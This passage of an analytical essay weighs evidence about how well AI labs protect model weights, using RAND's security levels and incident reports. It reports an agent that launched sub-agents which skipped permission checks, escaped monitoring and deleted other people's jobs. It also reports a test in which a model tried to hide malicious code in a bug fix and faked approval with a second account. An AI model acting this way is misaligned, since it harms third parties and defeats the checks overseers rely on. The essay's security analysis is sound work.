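Anthropic has since given its own account of the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The account, as relayed by rud.is, is more technical than Fortune's story about a Discord group and apparently concerns the same incident. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, and the group had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

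Anthropic found that nobody had accessed weights or customer data. That is plausible because an API key does not let its holder read the weight files. To steal the weights, the group would have needed another way into the machines that store or run them. The incident is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's weight storage is weak.

The incident reveals more about the company's suppliers and its ability to notice misuse. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The 90 minutes measure how quickly it responded, while the two weeks are closer to a measure of how quickly it detected the misuse. Even a company that responds quickly can lose a great deal before it learns of a problem.

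Anthropic uses two marks of a successful distillation attack, about 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the model trained on them. One request every two minutes for two weeks would have been enough to collect that many transcripts. thezvi regards distillation as the main worry in this case. Nothing indicates that the group attempted it, and Anthropic reviewed the logs.

Another incident involved a system more like those that might hold weights. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. One deleted a large number of other people's jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were missing. The company believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but it has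 no monitoring record to check this against.

An agent that had read sensitive files but left everything in place would not have prompted such a complaint, though limits on outgoing data might have stopped it from sending the files anywhere. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of those clusters.

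In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, hacked OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). The researchers are not known to have reached any model's weights.

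Three people with a commercial AI model fall well short of the ten professionals in RAND's description of SL3. If they had reached the weights, that would have been strong evidence against an SL3 rating. Their intrusion shows only that a small team could get into some part of OpenAI. Labs rightly guard their weights more closely than a website, so concluding that the team could also have reached the weights would require evidence that the weights share accounts, networks or staff with the part they entered.

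Publicity distorts this evidence too, since outsiders know Anthropic's incidents in such detail largely because it published them.

### How RAND estimated what attackers could do

RAND also had few known thefts to study when it wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, so its researchers broke the question into parts. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, such as using stolen passwords, tampering with a supplier's software, entering a building, and bribing or threatening an employee. Then they assessed how feasible each attack would be for each of five categories of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

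Many of the attacks have been used against other targets. An attacker who can forge a login at a bank or a ministry can probably do so at an AI company with similar software. So a reader can judge the attack feasible even if nobody has tried it against a lab, or if somebody succeeded and kept quiet. Because there are far more banks, ministries and software companies than frontier labs, it is also much more likely that at least one victim among them has noticed the technique and described it.

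The theft of a signing key from Microsoft, one of the richest technology companies in the world, is a good precedent for weight theft. Like a weight file, a key is valuable because of the numbers it contains, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. In 2023, hackers linked to China used the key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

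A signing key would fit on a sheet of paper, while a frontier model can take up terabytes. Many systems need to use keys, and employees have to read email, but hardly anyone needs to read a whole weight file. A lab can therefore restrict access and slow down transfers in ways that would be useless for keys or too disruptive for email. This is the best reason to think that weights are easier to protect than most secrets, and experience from other industries will tend to understate how well a determined lab could protect its weights.

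A lab, however, has to defend against every kind of attack at once. Suppose each of the 38 attacks on RAND's list has a 2% chance of success, the chances are independent, and the attacker can try them all. The chance that they all fail is 0.98^38, or about 46%, so the attacker would more likely than not get the weights. If each attack has a 0.1% chance, the attacker's overall chance falls to about 4%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attacks are not independent and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. But they show why weights may still be easy to steal from a lab that defends well against most of the attacks.

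Precedents also form a skewed sample, because people mostly hear about attacks that worked and were then discovered. Failed attempts rarely make the news, which makes attackers look more successful than they are. The best operations may never come to light, which makes attackers look less capable than they are. RAND used expert judgement to correct for this, and the experts disagreed most about state attackers. With this method, people can at least debate the evidence from many other kinds of events in public, instead of waiting for a weight theft to come to light.

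### Attackers improve while the record stands still

Past safety is a guide to future safety only if attackers stay about as capable as they were. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people misused Claude for cyberattacks. The company concluded that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individuals. The cases include only misuse that Anthropic caught, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. They are still good evidence that individuals can now do more.

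A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion. According to rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July 2026, after removing their normal safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious one, an AI agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to fake approval for the change. RAND also lists tampering with a supplier's software as a way to steal weights. But the agent had picked the wrong target, and an attempt on an open-source project does not show that a model could get through a lab's defences.

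Such progress can lower a lab's security level even if the lab changes nothing, because RAND defines each level by the attackers a lab can stop. If AI lets one person do the work of ten, a single hacker can mount what used to be an SL3 operation. Defences that could barely stop the SL2 attackers of 2024 would then no longer qualify as SL2. Both security ratings and RAND's lists of recommended measures therefore need dates.

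The same progress reduces the value of years without a known theft. Attackers in the most recent years were most like today's, but thefts from those years have had the least time to become public. Suppose that attackers' chance of success has doubled every year, that all thefts eventually become public, and that the average wait is four years. The last column multiplies the two columns before it.

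| Period | Chance that a theft from then is known | Attackers' chance of success, compared with the past year | Value as evidence, in fully observed current years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past year | 12% | 1 | 0.12 |
| One to two years ago | 31% | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| Two to three years ago | 46% | 1/4 | 0.12 |
| Three to four years ago | 58% | 1/8 | 0.07 |

Together, four years without a known theft provide as much evidence about protection against today's attackers as a little under half of one fully observed year. If attackers had not improved, the four years would count as about one and a half.

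Defenders have AI too, and a lab may have much better protection now than in 2023. If so, the old record is out of date for a second reason, because it describes defences the lab no longer uses. It is uncertain which side has gained more, but Anthropic expects the defender's job to get harder. According to rud.is, Anthropic argues in its August report that new data centres with uneven security add places to attack, and that models improve faster than defences mature.

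Anthropic also expects more people to want the weights. Stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities in other ways, so theft becomes relatively more attractive. That weakens one of the better reasons for doubting that a state would try to steal the weights. Recent discoveries also make them more valuable. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that leading AI companies had found weaknesses that threaten current encryption. An intelligence service that has been storing other countries' encrypted messages would have an obvious use for a model that could find such weaknesses.

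### One assessment against four years of silence

The likelihood-ratio method can compare a credible assessment with the absence of a known theft. Suppose a reader thinks a lab's protection against states is equally likely to be strong or weak. As before, a state's attempt succeeds 5% of the time against strong protection and 80% of the time against weak protection. Each year there is a 50% chance of an attempt, and a successful theft has a 10% chance of becoming public. Four years without a known theft are then about 1.17 times as likely if protection is strong as if it is weak.

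Suppose, using invented numbers, that assessors with internal access would rate a weakly protected lab below SL4 90% of the time and would mistakenly give a strongly protected lab the same rating 20% of the time. A low rating from them is then 4.5 times as likely if the lab is weakly protected as it is if the lab is strongly protected. Assessors without internal access make more mistakes. If their figures are 80% and 40%, their low rating is only twice as likely if the lab is weakly protected, so it is weaker evidence.

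| What the reader learns | Belief in strong protection, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| Four years without a known theft | 54% |
| A low rating from assessors without internal access | 33% |
| A low rating from assessors with internal access | 18% |
| Four years without a known theft and a low rating from outside | 37% |
| Four years without a known theft and a low rating from inside | 21% |

Even if the reader accepts Anthropic's objection and treats RAND's rating as outside work, the rating shifts their estimate about four times as much as four years without a known theft. Offsetting the rating would take about 18 years without a known theft if it is treated as outside work, and about 39 years if it is treated as inside work. Allowing for the improvement in attackers would further reduce the effect of the four years, to about 52%.

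The comparison can come out differently under other assumptions. If a state attempted a theft in 90% of years and half of all successful thefts became public, four years of silence would raise the reader's belief to 84%, and it would still be 55% after a low rating from inside assessors. Someone who trusts the record more than the assessors therefore has to believe that states attempt thefts in most years and that successful thefts often become public, which is hard to reconcile with what is known about espionage.

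A rating can also be uninformative. If assessors would put every lab below SL4 whatever its defences, because nobody has yet shown them what SL4 looks like, a low rating has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's belief about a lab's security. A lab that thinks RAND has treated it this way could let outside testers try to steal a dummy weight file. If a strongly protected lab would pass such a test 80% of the time and a weakly protected one 10% of the time, a single pass would raise the reader's belief that the lab is strongly protected from 50% to 89%, as much as about 54 years without a known theft would.
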